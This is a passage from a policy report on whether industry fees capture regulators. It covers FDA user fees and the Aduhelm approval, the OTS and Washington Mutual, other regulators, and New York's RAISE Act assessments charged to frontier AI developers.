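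The FDA approved Biogen's Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm through accelerated approval, which allows a drug on the market if it has an effect, such as removing amyloid, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The agency's advisers had not considered whether removing amyloid met that standard. Three of them resigned, including Kesselheim, a co-author of the studies of approval evidence. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year. Medicare mostly declined to cover the drug outside clinical trials, and Biogen discontinued it in 2024.

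Staff of two House committees investigated the FDA's approval of aducanumab (Aduhelm) and published *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* in December 2022. They counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen, the drug's maker, in a single year, and found that the agency had not properly documented its contacts. The FDA and Biogen had also written a joint briefing document for the agency's advisers. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* (2025) examined 24 accelerated approvals and raised concerns about three, including aducanumab's.

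The fee gave the FDA no reason to approve the drug, because Biogen paid about $2.9 million to apply and would have paid the same for a rejection. At the drug's original price, a year's treatment for 53 patients would have covered the fee. The deadline did not decide the outcome either, since a rejection would also have met it.

Any influence the fees had was less direct. They help pay for regular meetings with companies, and nearly three decades of these meetings may have made close collaboration seem normal. Congress had also used fee renewals to confirm and expand the rules for accelerated approval. But the 115 contacts far exceeded the meetings the FDA promises in its commitment letter, and other explanations also fit the record. Alzheimer's patients had few treatments, and their main charity, which accepts money from drug companies including Biogen, campaigned for approval. The FDA officials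 who favored the drug may simply have believed it worked. A later antibody of the same type, lecanemab, modestly slowed decline in a large trial.

The record fits part of Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. A statute and a committee of experts provide a testable standard, and the FDA arguably departed from it. Biogen also pressed for approval, but the investigators found no evidence that this pressure worked because companies fund the agency.

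Elevidys, a gene therapy for a fatal muscle-wasting disease, is another recent case, like aducanumab, of officials approving a drug over reviewers' doubts. The review team wanted to reject it, but the head of the FDA's biologics center reportedly overruled them, according to Eglovitch, and two patients' deaths later appeared to be linked to it. At the July 2025 meeting, Kaylin Bower, who founded a multiple sclerosis advocacy group, raised the case and worried that provisions connected to the fee law had lowered the standard of evidence.

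### What defenders of the fees say

Akin Gump's summary of the fee law's renewal makes the usual point that the law does not presuppose any outcome for an application. This is a good answer to the charge that companies buy approvals, but a weaker one to the charge that they shape the program, since the total the FDA receives in fees every five years depends on an agreement with them.

Defenders also point out that Congress writes the law. ASPE's *FDA User Fee Issue Brief*, from the health department's policy office, notes that Congress authorizes both the fees and the taxpayers' share. Congress does sometimes assert itself. In September 2022 it renewed the fees without the policy changes that a Senate committee had added. That December it tightened the rules on accelerated approval in a general spending law, allowing the FDA to require that a follow-up trial be under way before approving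 a drug this way. But Congress seldom rewrites the deal between the FDA and industry, which arrives with a deadline and thousands of jobs at stake.

Patients wanted speed too, as the AIDS protests had shown, and most of them probably still do. *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021* (Ziaks, Koda and colleagues, 2026) examined the minutes of 22 meetings that the FDA held with patient groups and others during the last three renewals. Participants or the FDA brought up "regulatory flexibility" at 18 of them, safety monitoring after approval at 14, and speed at 11. But of 54 attendees in the latest round, 45 had financial, leadership or collaborative ties to drug companies, so the meetings are a poor way to find out what most patients want.

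Patient groups can be sincere despite those ties, since a parent whose child has a fatal disease may want flexible rules without being paid to. The FDA also chose some of the topics to match its talks with industry, so the counts partly reflect industry's agenda. Still, few groups that want stricter evidence seem to attend, and the insurers that pay for the drugs attended only once, before the 2012 renewal.

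David Kessler, the FDA commissioner who helped establish the fees, told the watchdog group POGO that "on balance, the FDA is stronger" because of them, but that "subtle biases" could creep in (*FDA Depends on Industry Funding*). Michael Carome of Public Citizen told POGO that the system had tilted the agency toward industry.

### The Trump administration's complaints and its vouchers

In 2024, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who became health secretary in February 2025, complained in The Wall Street Journal that the fees gave the drug industry power over the FDA's funding and kept small companies out. Makary, his first FDA commissioner, mostly stressed the burden on small companies and individual inventors. Lowering the fees would ease that burden, but it would make the FDA less dependent on industry only if taxpayers replaced the money.

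By November 2025 the administration appeared to have put aside its "long-standing unease" with the fees and was negotiating pragmatically, according to BioCentury's *As PDUFA VIII talks begin, FDA wants ‘America First’ on the table* (2025). The resulting agreement would keep the fee system.

Meanwhile officials were offering some companies a much faster review outside the fee agreement. On June 17, 2025, Makary announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, which promised a decision in one to two months. To qualify, a drug had to serve a national priority, such as addressing a health crisis, meeting an unmet need or increasing domestic manufacturing (Florence and Turow, *FDA Commissioner Launches Pilot Program To Speed Review of Certain Drugs*, 2025). *FDA chief's bid to speed drug reviews hits turbulence* (Axios, 2026) reported that the FDA had awarded 18 vouchers by January 2026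 and that critics said the selection was opaque and controlled by political appointees. In November 2025 the White House announced vouchers for two companies' obesity drugs together with the companies' promises to cut prices.

Staff working on one anti-obesity pill learned they could skip certain regulatory steps to meet the deadlines, according to PBS's *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns*. Kesselheim told PBS that the FDA can't do its usual detailed review in so little time. Agency staff told the AP that the push for speed was adding to anxiety and fear in a drug center already depleted by the staff cuts.

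Makary stepped down in May 2026, and the voucher program seems to have stalled. BioSpace's *FDA's commissioner voucher program reportedly shuttered ahead of Senate vote on Overton* relayed a Reuters report, based on six anonymous sources, that the FDA had stopped advancing new voucher applications, though the FDA said the pilot was ongoing. Of the 22 drugs with vouchers, the FDA had approved 12, five of them after Makary left. Many safety problems take years to emerge, so no one can yet say whether the fast reviews missed any.

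An ordinary fee buys the same review for every company that pays it, under goals that the FDA publishes, while vouchers go to companies that officials pick. In Stigler's terms, a voucher is closer than a fee to a favor that a politician can trade. Offering vouchers required no change in how companies fund the agency, and a fully tax-funded FDA could have offered them too.

The FDA's standards also face political pressure. The agency is reviewing the safety of the abortion pill mifepristone at President Trump's request, and senators' demands over abortion helped end Heidi Overton's nomination for commissioner in November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House pulls FDA nominee Heidi Overton after wavering support* (2026). The next nominee will face a Senate controlled by Democrats (Lupkin, *After the White House pulls its nominee to lead the FDA*, 2026), as will the fee renewal.

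### What reformers propose

The most sweeping proposal is to end the fees. After the Inspector General's 2003 report, Public Citizen argued that only a purely government-funded agency would be independent enough to keep unsafe or ineffective drugs off the market. Replacing the 2024 fees would cost taxpayers about $1.3 billion a year, or roughly $4 for each American. The public already pays some of this, because companies pass part of the fees on in drug prices, as ASPE notes. A harder problem is that Congress might not keep paying. It let the FDA fall badly behind on reviews when taxpayers funded every reviewer, and a tax-funded agency would be more exposed to a hostile appropriations committee.

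Others accept the fees and want to change what the FDA promises in return. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* treats the fee laws as a way to redirect the agency's priorities, given the lack of political will to fund it entirely with taxes. In 2003 the HHS Office of Inspector General suggested adding a month or two to reviews that involve outside advisers, and perhaps to all standard reviews. It also wanted the FDA to publish a plain explanation of each approval and refusal. The 2012 renewal of the fee law lengthened reviews of drugs with new active ingredients, so the renewals, negotiated every five years, can extend deadlines as well as shorten them.

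Ziaks and colleagues want the FDA to bring in more people without ties to drug companies. That would cost little, but the public meetings are mainly listening sessions, and the new participants would hear the same presentations. Letting independent groups join the negotiations would be a bigger change, because they could then insist on goals for finishing the safety studies that companies promise at approval, and not only for the speed of decisions.

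Congress could also make the fee authority permanent, as it did for the NRC. Companies would lose their regular chance to attach policy changes to a law that must pass, and reviewers would no longer face possible layoffs every five years. But if Olson is right that the threat of losing the fees made the FDA meet its goals, reviews might slow again. Patient groups and safety advocates would also lose the only regular occasion when Congress has to look at the program.

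## What do other regulators show about fees and capture?

A company must deal with the FDA to sell a drug in the United States and with the NRC to run a commercial reactor there. Banks, however, can choose among several agencies that issue charters, the licenses under which banks operate. A bank that dislikes its regulator can apply to another and pay its fees there instead. In some other industries, regulators failed badly even though they did not depend on fees.

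### The Office of Thrift Supervision and Washington Mutual

Congress created the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) in 1989 to charter and supervise thrifts, which are banks that mostly make home loans. Each thrift paid OTS a fee twice a year, based on its size, condition and complexity, so the agency's income fell whenever a thrift left. Washington Mutual (WaMu), a Seattle bank, paid the most. According to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 staff report from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, WaMu paid at least $30 million a year from 2003 to 2008, or 12 to 15 percent of OTS's revenue. OTS oversaw about 765 institutions in 2009, so WaMu paid roughly a hundred times as much as the average thrift.

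Over those years WaMu moved from ordinary 30-year mortgages into much riskier loans. One of its main products was the Option ARM, an adjustable-rate mortgage that let borrowers pay so little each month that their debt could grow. Between 2004 and 2008 OTS examiners identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank, but the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that OTS officials never discussed enforcement among themselves until 2008. In 2005 the lead examiner at WaMu wrote that it was hard to justify more than "constantly nagging" a bank that wasn't losing money. Under OTS's own handbook, examiners were not supposed to excuse high risk because of current profits.

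In October 2006 the federal bank regulators jointly told lenders to check that borrowers could afford their full payments, not only the low introductory ones. While the guidance was being drafted, OTS had argued for looser standards, using data from WaMu. WaMu then calculated that complying could cut its Option ARM lending by a third, and its chief risk officer advised waiting until someone made the bank comply. OTS gave its thrifts extra time to comply. It also refused to let WaMu's backup regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), check the bank's loan files.

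OTS rated WaMu "fundamentally sound" until February 2008 and closed it that September. WaMu had $307 billion in assets, and its failure was the largest of any bank in US history. In a 2007 email, OTS director John Reich had called WaMu's chief executive "my largest constituent." In July 2008, Reich wrote to the chief executive to apologize for how he was breaking the news of a mild, nonpublic agreement to fix the bank's problems.

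The Senate investigators blamed OTS's inaction mainly on its deference to bank managers, demoralized examiners and a narrow focus on short-term profits. They said only that its dependence on WaMu's fees may have given it a reason to avoid enforcement, since a tough regulator might drive the bank to another charter. They had little evidence for this. A former WaMu risk officer had wondered whether OTS could have survived the bank's failure, and the Treasury's inspector general had said the fees should never have been a factor. The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision* summarized the findings more bluntly as regulatory capture.

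The FDIC is a useful comparison because it also monitored WaMu. It collects insurance premiums from banks whichever agency charters them, so it would not have lost WaMu's premiums if the bank had switched regulators. OTS rated WaMu satisfactory through 2007 because the bank was profitable, and the FDIC accepted that rating for the same reason. Fee dependence therefore isn't needed to explain OTS's leniency in those years.

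The two agencies later came into conflict. According to *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (Levin, 2010), OTS's western regional director told his staff in 2006 to keep the FDIC out of examinations of highly rated thrifts. In the summer of 2008 the FDIC pressed OTS to lower WaMu's rating again, and OTS resisted for more than a month, until the FDIC lowered it alone. But the FDIC also had money at stake, because its insurance fund held about $45 billion and could have run out if WaMu had failed without a buyer. So the conflict could have come from OTS's fear of losing WaMu's fees, the FDIC's fear of a huge bill, or both.

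The Treasury Department's inspector general had completed 18 reviews of failed institutions since mid-2007, and found that both OTS and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) had often seen the warning signs but acted too late (Treasury OIG, 2010). The OCC charters national banks and is also funded by their fees. Reich blamed WaMu's collapse on a run by depositors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WaMu failed because of run on bank, former regulatory chief says*. Depositors did withdraw about $17 billion in WaMu's last days, but the bank had already lost billions of dollars on the kind of lending OTS had been criticizing for years.

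### Countrywide changes regulators

In March 2007 Countrywide Financial, one of the largest US mortgage lenders, switched from a national bank charter to a thrift charter, which moved it from the OCC to OTS. American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* reported that the move involved $88.9 billion in assets and that the company wanted a more streamlined regulatory structure, which some people also thought was more tolerant. OTS's deputy director, Scott Polakoff, said the agency had told Countrywide not to expect easier treatment.

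Washington Mutual paid the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) about $100 for every $1 million of its assets. At that rate, Countrywide would have paid around $9 million a year, about 4 percent of OTS's income. UPI (2008), summarizing a Washington Post investigation, reported that OTS competed with other regulators for the largest financial firms.

The move came too late to explain Countrywide's bad loans, many of which it had made while the OCC was its regulator. Neither agency took public enforcement action against the bank. But the switch showed that a very large bank could leave its regulator whenever it chose, so an OTS official would have had good reason to worry about losing WaMu. *Neglect and Inaction* (2009), from the Center for Responsible Lending, a consumer advocacy group, argued that this worry had made both the OTS and the OCC reluctant to act, though any such reluctance did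 not keep Countrywide at the OCC.

### Testing the effect of the fee itself

Large banks pay higher fees than small ones but also differ from them in many other ways, so a simple comparison can't isolate the effect of the fees. *Funding and Incentives of Regulators* (Kisin and Manela, 2014) addresses this problem by using the structure of the fee schedules. A bank's fee rises with its assets, but the rate drops at set thresholds, much as income tax rates change between brackets.

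In an invented example, a regulator charges banks $100 per $1 million of assets up to $1 billion and $60 per $1 million above that. An extra $100 million of assets adds $10,000 to a bank's fee below the threshold and $6,000 above it. Larger banks also tend to hold less capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, for reasons unrelated to fees, but those reasons shouldn't suddenly change at $1 billion. Suppose the capital ratio falls by 0.10 percentage points per extra $100 million of assets below the threshold and by 0.08 points above it. Dividing the 0.02-point difference by the $4,000 difference in fees gives an estimated 0.005-point fall in the capital ratio for each extra $1,000 of fees. Economists call this method a regression kink design.

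Kisin and Manela found that banks paying higher fees had less capital relative to their assets and took more risk, and concluded that regulators were more lenient toward them. This is more direct evidence than any available on the NRC or the FDA, because the study compares banks that paid different fees to the same type of agency.

The estimate has weaknesses. It is valid only if nothing else changes at the same asset thresholds, and other banking rules also use round numbers of assets. It covers banks near the thresholds, so it may not apply to a bank as large as WaMu. Bank ratings are confidential, so outside researchers infer leniency largely from balance sheets, and a bank might take more risk for reasons unrelated to leniency. The study was still a working paper when *Supervisory Incentives in a Banking Union* cited it in its 2017 version.

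A second study points to a different cause of leniency. State and federal supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks, on a schedule that the banks can't influence. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the ratings the two gave the same banks. Federal supervisors lowered ratings about twice as often as state supervisors. States whose supervisors were more lenient than the federal ones also had more problem banks and more failures, according to an abstract of the paper.

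In the version published in 2014, the researchers linked the gap between state and federal supervisors to the states' greater concern for their local economies and, to some extent, to more limited resources. They found no support for explanations based on regulators' self-interest, such as officials hoping for jobs at banks. Fees could also seem to explain the gap, since state agencies generally charge the banks they charter and can lose them to a national charter, while the federal supervisors in the rotation don't bill for examinations. But a state that is lenient with a bank because it worries about local lending might do the same if taxpayers paid its examiners.

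### Drug regulators outside the United States

Nearly all rich countries now charge drug companies for reviews, but the share of regulators' budgets that these fees cover varies widely. Demasi (2022) asked six regulators about their budgets and decisions for *From FDA to MHRA*, an article in the medical journal BMJ. The figures are for 2020 and 2021.

| Regulator | Budget from industry | Decisions that were approvals | New drugs approved by expedited routes | Routinely gets patient-level trial data |
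|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 50.5% | 83% | 16% | No |
| United States (FDA) | 65% | 69% | 68% | Yes |
| Japan | 85% | Not disclosed | 26% | Yes |
| United Kingdom (MHRA) | 86% | 98.5% | 36% | No |
| European Union (EMA) | 89% | 88% | 50% | No |
| Australia (TGA) | 96% | 94% | 20% | No |

The FDA's approval rate is for its drug center, and the 65 percent is the share of its whole human drugs budget that comes from industry fees. In 2024, fees paid for 78 percent of the program that reviews prescription drugs.

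The three agencies with the highest fee shares approved a larger proportion of drugs than Canada or the FDA's drug center. With only five approval rates to compare, the difference could easily be chance, and it also has possible explanations other than capture. Companies often apply to Australia or the United Kingdom after a larger regulator has accepted a drug, so those two countries receive fewer weak applications. Companies also withdraw applications they expect to lose, and these are not counted as refusals.

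The other columns don't fit the fee explanation well. The FDA had the second-lowest fee share and used expedited routes most, while Australia's regulator had the highest share and used them less than every agency except Canada's. Only the FDA and Japan's regulator routinely obtain data on individual patients, which let reviewers rerun a company's analysis instead of relying on its summary. Canada's regulator doesn't routinely obtain these data, although taxpayers cover about half of its budget.

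Time trends don't settle the matter either. Fees supplied 20 percent of the European Medicines Agency's (EMA) budget in 1995, 75 percent in 2010 and 89 percent by the time of the BMJ investigation, but drugs and trial methods changed over the same years. The European Union has since tied the fees more closely to the cost of the work, under rules that took effect in January 2025, but the EMA still depends on them.

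Australia's regulator told Demasi that its fees create no conflict of interest because legislation sets them. This is a reasonable defense against the claim that companies buy individual decisions. Courtney Davis, a sociologist at King's College London, objected instead to the FDA's negotiations with industry, which she called the worst kind of arrangement. She preferred general taxation or a levy on drug companies. A levy would raise the same money from the same companies without negotiating with them.

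Drug companies in Europe, unlike those in the United States, can often choose their reviewer. The EMA handles the most innovative drugs, but for many others a company can ask one country's agency to lead the assessment, and other countries then decide whether to recognize the result. The lead agency earns fees for the work. *Regulating Medicines in Europe* (Abraham and Lewis, 2000) describes national agencies competing for this business in the 1990s, largely on speed. In 2005 a House of Commons committee worried that Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) could lose sight of public health "as it seeks to win fee income from the companies."

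This competition is weaker than the one for bank charters. A company chooses a lead reviewer for only one product, and because other countries can object to the result, it has some reason to pick an agency whose judgment they trust. Agencies could still lose the fee income. National agencies also do the scientific work on applications to the EMA for a share of its fees, and the MHRA lost that work when Britain left the European Union.

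### Capture without dependence on fees

After an earthquake and tsunami led to three reactor meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011, the Japanese parliament appointed an independent commission, chaired by Kiyoshi Kurokawa. In its 2012 report, the commission called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" and blamed collusion among the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). It described their relationship as regulatory capture.

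The main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The government funded it from its own budget, partly through a tax on electricity, rather than by billing TEPCO for inspections as the NRC would. The commission found that the agency and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to reach the site could cut off all its electricity. The agency did not make TEPCO fix the problem. In the 1990s, another official body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, decided that plants need not prepare for a long loss of power and asked the utilities to help write the justification.

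TEPCO had influence partly because the regulators knew less about the plants than the owners did. The utilities also had strong reasons to resist new rules, which could have forced shutdowns and helped opponents who were suing over existing reactors. According to the commission, the regulators routinely asked operators for their views before introducing a rule. In 2012 Japan replaced the agency with a new regulator outside the ministry.

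The American case is similar. On April 20, 2010, a well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing the largest marine oil spill in US history. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected their royalties, and also regulated their safety. Congress set its budget, but much of the money came from rents on offshore leases, so MMS is an imperfect example of a regulator without industry money. However, companies owed those rents for using public land, regardless of what MMS did about safety.

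The royalties probably mattered more. In *Deep Water* (2011), the presidential commission on the spill concluded that raising revenue from leases had come to dominate the agency's safety work, and that its resources had not kept pace as drilling moved into deeper water. Industry and skeptical political appointees had repeatedly delayed or blocked tougher safety rules. The Interior Department's acting inspector general told Congress in 2010 that MMS had about 60 inspectors for nearly 4,000 facilities in the Gulf. Her office had also found that inspectors in a Louisiana field office accepted sports tickets and hunting trips from companies, and that one inspected a company's platforms while negotiating for a job there.

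The Interior Department split MMS into separate offices for leasing, revenue and safety. The presidential commission considered MMS badly compromised by industry, but it still wanted oil companies to pay fees to fund their safety regulator, because Congress had underfunded the agency for years.

### FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private self-regulatory organization (SRO), writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 US brokerage firms. It took its present form in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. Some proposals for AI oversight use it as a model.

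FINRA receives no appropriation. Its members pay annual fees based mainly on their revenue and number of brokers, small charges on securities sales, and service fees for work such as registering brokers and reviewing stock offerings. FINRA also keeps the fines it imposes, which gives it a small financial reason to be strict, though its policies restrict how it can spend that money. Because thousands of firms pay, no single firm supplies a share of FINRA's income close to the share WaMu supplied of OTS's.

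People from the industry hold ten seats on FINRA's board, and member firms elect seven of them, but public members hold more seats. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules, inspects its work, and hears appeals from firms and brokers that FINRA has disciplined. A federal appeals court strengthened that supervision in November 2024, holding in Alpine Securities' case that FINRA probably can't expel a firm from the industry before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision.

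A brokerage firm that deals with the public usually can't choose another self-regulatory organization, because the law requires nearly all such firms to join FINRA. It can give up brokerage and offer only investment advice, which the SEC or the states supervise directly, and some firms have done so. That is a much bigger step than changing a bank charter, since it also changes what the firm may sell.

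FINRA's reputation suffered most from two frauds that came to light within months of each other. Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock market and a former board member of FINRA's predecessor, ran a secret investment business inside his brokerage firm and invented his clients' trades. When the scheme collapsed in December 2008, clients' statements showed about $65 billion that didn't exist. Allen Stanford used his Texas brokerage firm to sell about $7 billion in certificates of deposit from a bank he owned in Antigua.

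A committee of FINRA's board reviewed both cases in 2009 and found that at least five sources had warned FINRA's predecessor about Stanford's certificates between 2003 and 2005. Staff did not fully investigate, partly because they thought certificates from a foreign bank fell outside their authority. In Madoff's case, examiners had come across facts they should have asked about, but he had kept the fraud in the advisory business, which FINRA had no power to examine.

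The SEC also missed both frauds, although it had wider powers and a budget set by Congress. Its inspector general reported in 2009 that the agency had received six substantial complaints about Madoff since 1992 and had never checked with an outside party whether his trades took place. In 2010 he reported that SEC examiners in Fort Worth had suspected since 1997 that Stanford was running a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money.

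This makes it hard to blame industry funding for FINRA's failures. There is no sign that either man's dues protected him. Madoff's standing in the industry may have made examiners less suspicious, but it also seems to have impressed SEC staff. FINRA's limited authority, which comes from the law rather than its funding, better explains part of its record. A private body can examine only what its statute and its members' contracts cover, so a firm can keep its worst conduct outside those limits.

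### What the harmful cases have in common

| Regulator | Main source of money | Could a payer leave? | Competing job or loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTS | Fees from each thrift | Yes, for another charter | Encouraging a competitive thrift industry |
| European drug agencies | Fees for each application | Partly, by choosing another lead agency | Winning assessment work |
| Japan's nuclear regulator | Government budget | No | Its ministry promoted nuclear power |
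| MMS | Appropriations and lease rents | Only by giving up offshore drilling | Raising money from oil leases |
| FINRA | Fees from member firms | Only by giving up brokerage | Industry seats on the board |

The strongest suspicions about fees arise where payers can switch to another regulator. This problem was worst at OTS because one payer, WaMu, supplied so much of its income. Payer concentration alone might have done less harm. If WaMu had been unable to leave, its failure would still have hurt OTS's finances, giving OTS a reason to stop it from taking reckless risks. But that incentive works slowly, and in 2005 the danger of losing WaMu to another regulator was more immediate than the danger of losing it to bankruptcy.

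OTS also had loose rules. Its examiners complained that their standards for sampling loans were ten years old and that they had no clear limit on how many bad loans were acceptable. The 2006 guidance was mostly worded as what banks "should" do, and OTS told WaMu that it considered the guidance flexible. Under rules like these, a regulator can be lenient toward a big payer without breaking any rule, and an outsider would struggle to identify the leniency. The inspectors general could criticize OTS mainly because its examiners had written down the problems every year.

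OTS, Japan's nuclear regulator and MMS all had a competing job, however they were funded. A competing job can have the same effect as a fee, because officials lose something when they close a plant or stop a well if their ministry wants more reactors or their office reports lease revenue as a measure of success. Ending industry fees wouldn't have helped in Japan or at MMS.

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 abolished OTS and moved supervision of federal thrifts to the OCC. Banks still pay the OCC's costs, but a national bank unhappy with the OCC can no longer switch to a federal charter with a different regulator. It can still switch to a state charter.

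## Which laws and proposals make AI developers pay for their own oversight?

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is one of very few enacted laws that charge AI developers for the government's work in overseeing them. It will start regulating the largest developers on January 1, 2027. Most other plans are still bills, drafts or announcements. They differ mainly in whether developers would pay a government office, an industry body, or assessors that the developers pick themselves.

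### New York's assessment

The RAISE Act covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Any company that trains one must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Most of the other duties apply to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

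Large developers must also pay. Under section 1428(4) of New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the state's Department of Financial Services (DFS) will assess them "in pro rata shares" for the cost of administering the law, including indirect costs. This is an annual fee that recovers the full cost. "Pro rata" means in proportion, but the Act doesn't specify to what. DFS could charge every developer the same amount, or charge by revenue, number of models, or staff hours spent on each developer. Charging by staff hours would work like the NRC's service fees, so a developer with many incidents would pay more.

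DFS has written a similar formula before, for the cryptocurrency firms it licenses. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, DFS splits the cost of examinations evenly among the firms and divides the cost of everyday supervision by size. Half of the supervision cost depends on the customer assets a firm holds and half on the number of transactions it handles. Each measure has small, medium and large tiers, and firms in the same tier pay the same amount. *NYDFS Virtual Currency Oversight Plan Lacks Clarity* (Cabral, Weed and Castaneda, 2023) gives the transaction tiers' shares as 5, 15 and 30 percent of the total supervision cost.

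Suppose supervision costs $10 million and DFS licenses ten small firms, four medium ones and two large ones. If each tier splits its share equally, each small firm pays $50,000 for the transaction half of the bill, each medium firm $375,000 and each large firm $1.5 million. Tiers make less sense for frontier AI, where so few companies qualify that a tier might contain only one. The head of DFS also chooses a multiplier in the crypto formula that adds part of the department's overhead. The term "indirect costs" in the RAISE Act would allow something similar.

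No assessment amount or formula for AI developers seems to have appeared by late November 2026. A compliance guide from National Law Review (2026) tells developers to track assessment payments but gives no amounts. The only public figure is for the state's own spending. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк усиливает контроль за ИИ*, a news article in Russian, reports that the state budget sets aside $10.4 million for computer systems and a team to enforce the law. It isn't clear whether the first assessments will repay that sum.

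### The office that will send the bills

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within DFS, will administer the law. Governor Kathy Hochul announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, on September 21, 2026. Gilman is a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The local radio station WRFA reported that existing DFS staff were already working on the law and that more full-time hires would follow.

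DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Large developers must register by January 1 and renew their disclosure statements at least every two years. The Paypers (2026), a payments trade publication, names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies affected. DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed, so the public will at least be able to see which companies make up the fee base.

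The Act bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in New York unless it has paid its share, but the penalty for not paying looks mild. The $1,000 daily fine applies to missing or false disclosures. A developer that pays late owes "an amount equal to the assessments owed," which could mean the original debt or a second charge of the same size.

This arrangement resembles the NRC's in most respects. DIGIT can recover its costs whatever it decides about a developer, so it gains no money by being lenient. The charge has no expiry date, and developers don't renegotiate it every five years, as drug companies do with the FDA. They also can't change regulators as Countrywide did, because the law covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operating in New York, wherever the company has its headquarters. A developer could escape the law only by pulling its models out of the state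 and giving up its customers there.

The Act also leaves out some of the NRC's protections for payers. It doesn't cap charges or overhead, so developers who think the bill is too high would have to complain to DFS or lobby the legislature to shrink the office. A developer with almost no revenue pays nothing, even if investors have given it billions of dollars to train a frontier model.

Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether DIGIT is being lenient. The law exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risks from public records requests. DIGIT's annual reports, which start in 2028, will contain only anonymized and aggregated information about incidents. Investigators could reconstruct the Office of Thrift Supervision's failures at Washington Mutual because they had subpoena power and the examiners' files, which a researcher or journalist in New York would not have.

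Agencies other than DFS will do some of the oversight, which should make favoritism harder. On November 17 Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. She can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The assessment pays for DFS's administration of the Act, and the text doesn't mention the attorney general's costs, so the lawyers who sue a developer probably won't depend on that developer's payments.

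DIGIT will also get help from a new research center at Binghamton University, which will evaluate AI systems and review developers' safety plans. According to The Paypers, the center has $55 million in "donations and capital." Unlike developers, who must by law pay their assessments, donors can stop giving, so on Stigler's reasoning the donations need closer watching than the fee.

The biggest threat to DIGIT's income comes from the federal government. President Trump's December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the New York and California laws could be prime targets, and that Trump's later policy framework calls for Congress to override state laws on AI development. If a court struck down New York's law or Congress overrode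 it, DIGIT would lose both its oversight role and its authority to charge developers for it. Developers who disliked the assessment could therefore get rid of it by supporting a weaker federal law that overrides New York's, without lobbying the state.

### Europe's fee on online platforms

The European Union has charged the largest online platforms for their supervision since 2023, under the Digital Services Act. The fee applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. Each year the European Commission estimates what supervising them will cost and divides the total among them, mainly according to how many users each has. The first year's total was about €45 million. No company pays more than 0.05 percent of its worldwide net income for the previous year.

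Because the cap depends on profit, a company that loses money pays nothing, however many users it has, and profitable companies cover its share. Meta complained about this when it challenged its fee in court. A profit-based cap would work even less well for AI developers. OpenAI, for example, lost billions of dollars in 2024 while training some of the most capable models in the world, so it would have paid nothing.

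In cases brought by Meta and TikTok, the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set their fees on September 10, 2025, because the Commission had used the wrong kind of legal act. To divide the cost, the Commission needed a common method of counting each platform's users, and it had set out that method in the individual fee decisions. The Court held that the method was an essential part of the fee and belonged in a delegated act, a general regulation that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block.

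The companies didn't get their money back straight away, because the Court left the fees in effect for up to 12 months so that the Commission could adopt the method properly. The Commission's right to charge the platforms was never in doubt. It called the change a purely formal correction and said it would write the delegated act and then issue new fee decisions.

DFS could run into the same trouble, since New York's legislature left the whole formula to the department. If DFS puts the formula in a regulation, as it did for cryptocurrency firms, developers can comment before they owe anything. A formula that first appears on an invoice would be much easier to challenge. New York's administrative law generally treats an agency's statement of a fee as a rule that needs public notice, so DFS will probably have to issue a regulation.

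The EU's AI Act has no equivalent of the platform fee, so developers of general-purpose models don't pay the Commission's AI Office for supervising them. Developers of some high-risk systems, such as certain medical devices, pay private assessors called notified bodies to certify their products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed charging for the testing of certain high-risk systems that it would assess itself. Taxpayers would still pay the general cost of supervising frontier models.

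### Who would pay whom under the other plans

| Plan | Who would pay whom | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Charter Act | AI companies would pay charter fees to a new federal authority | Outline, not introduced as a bill |
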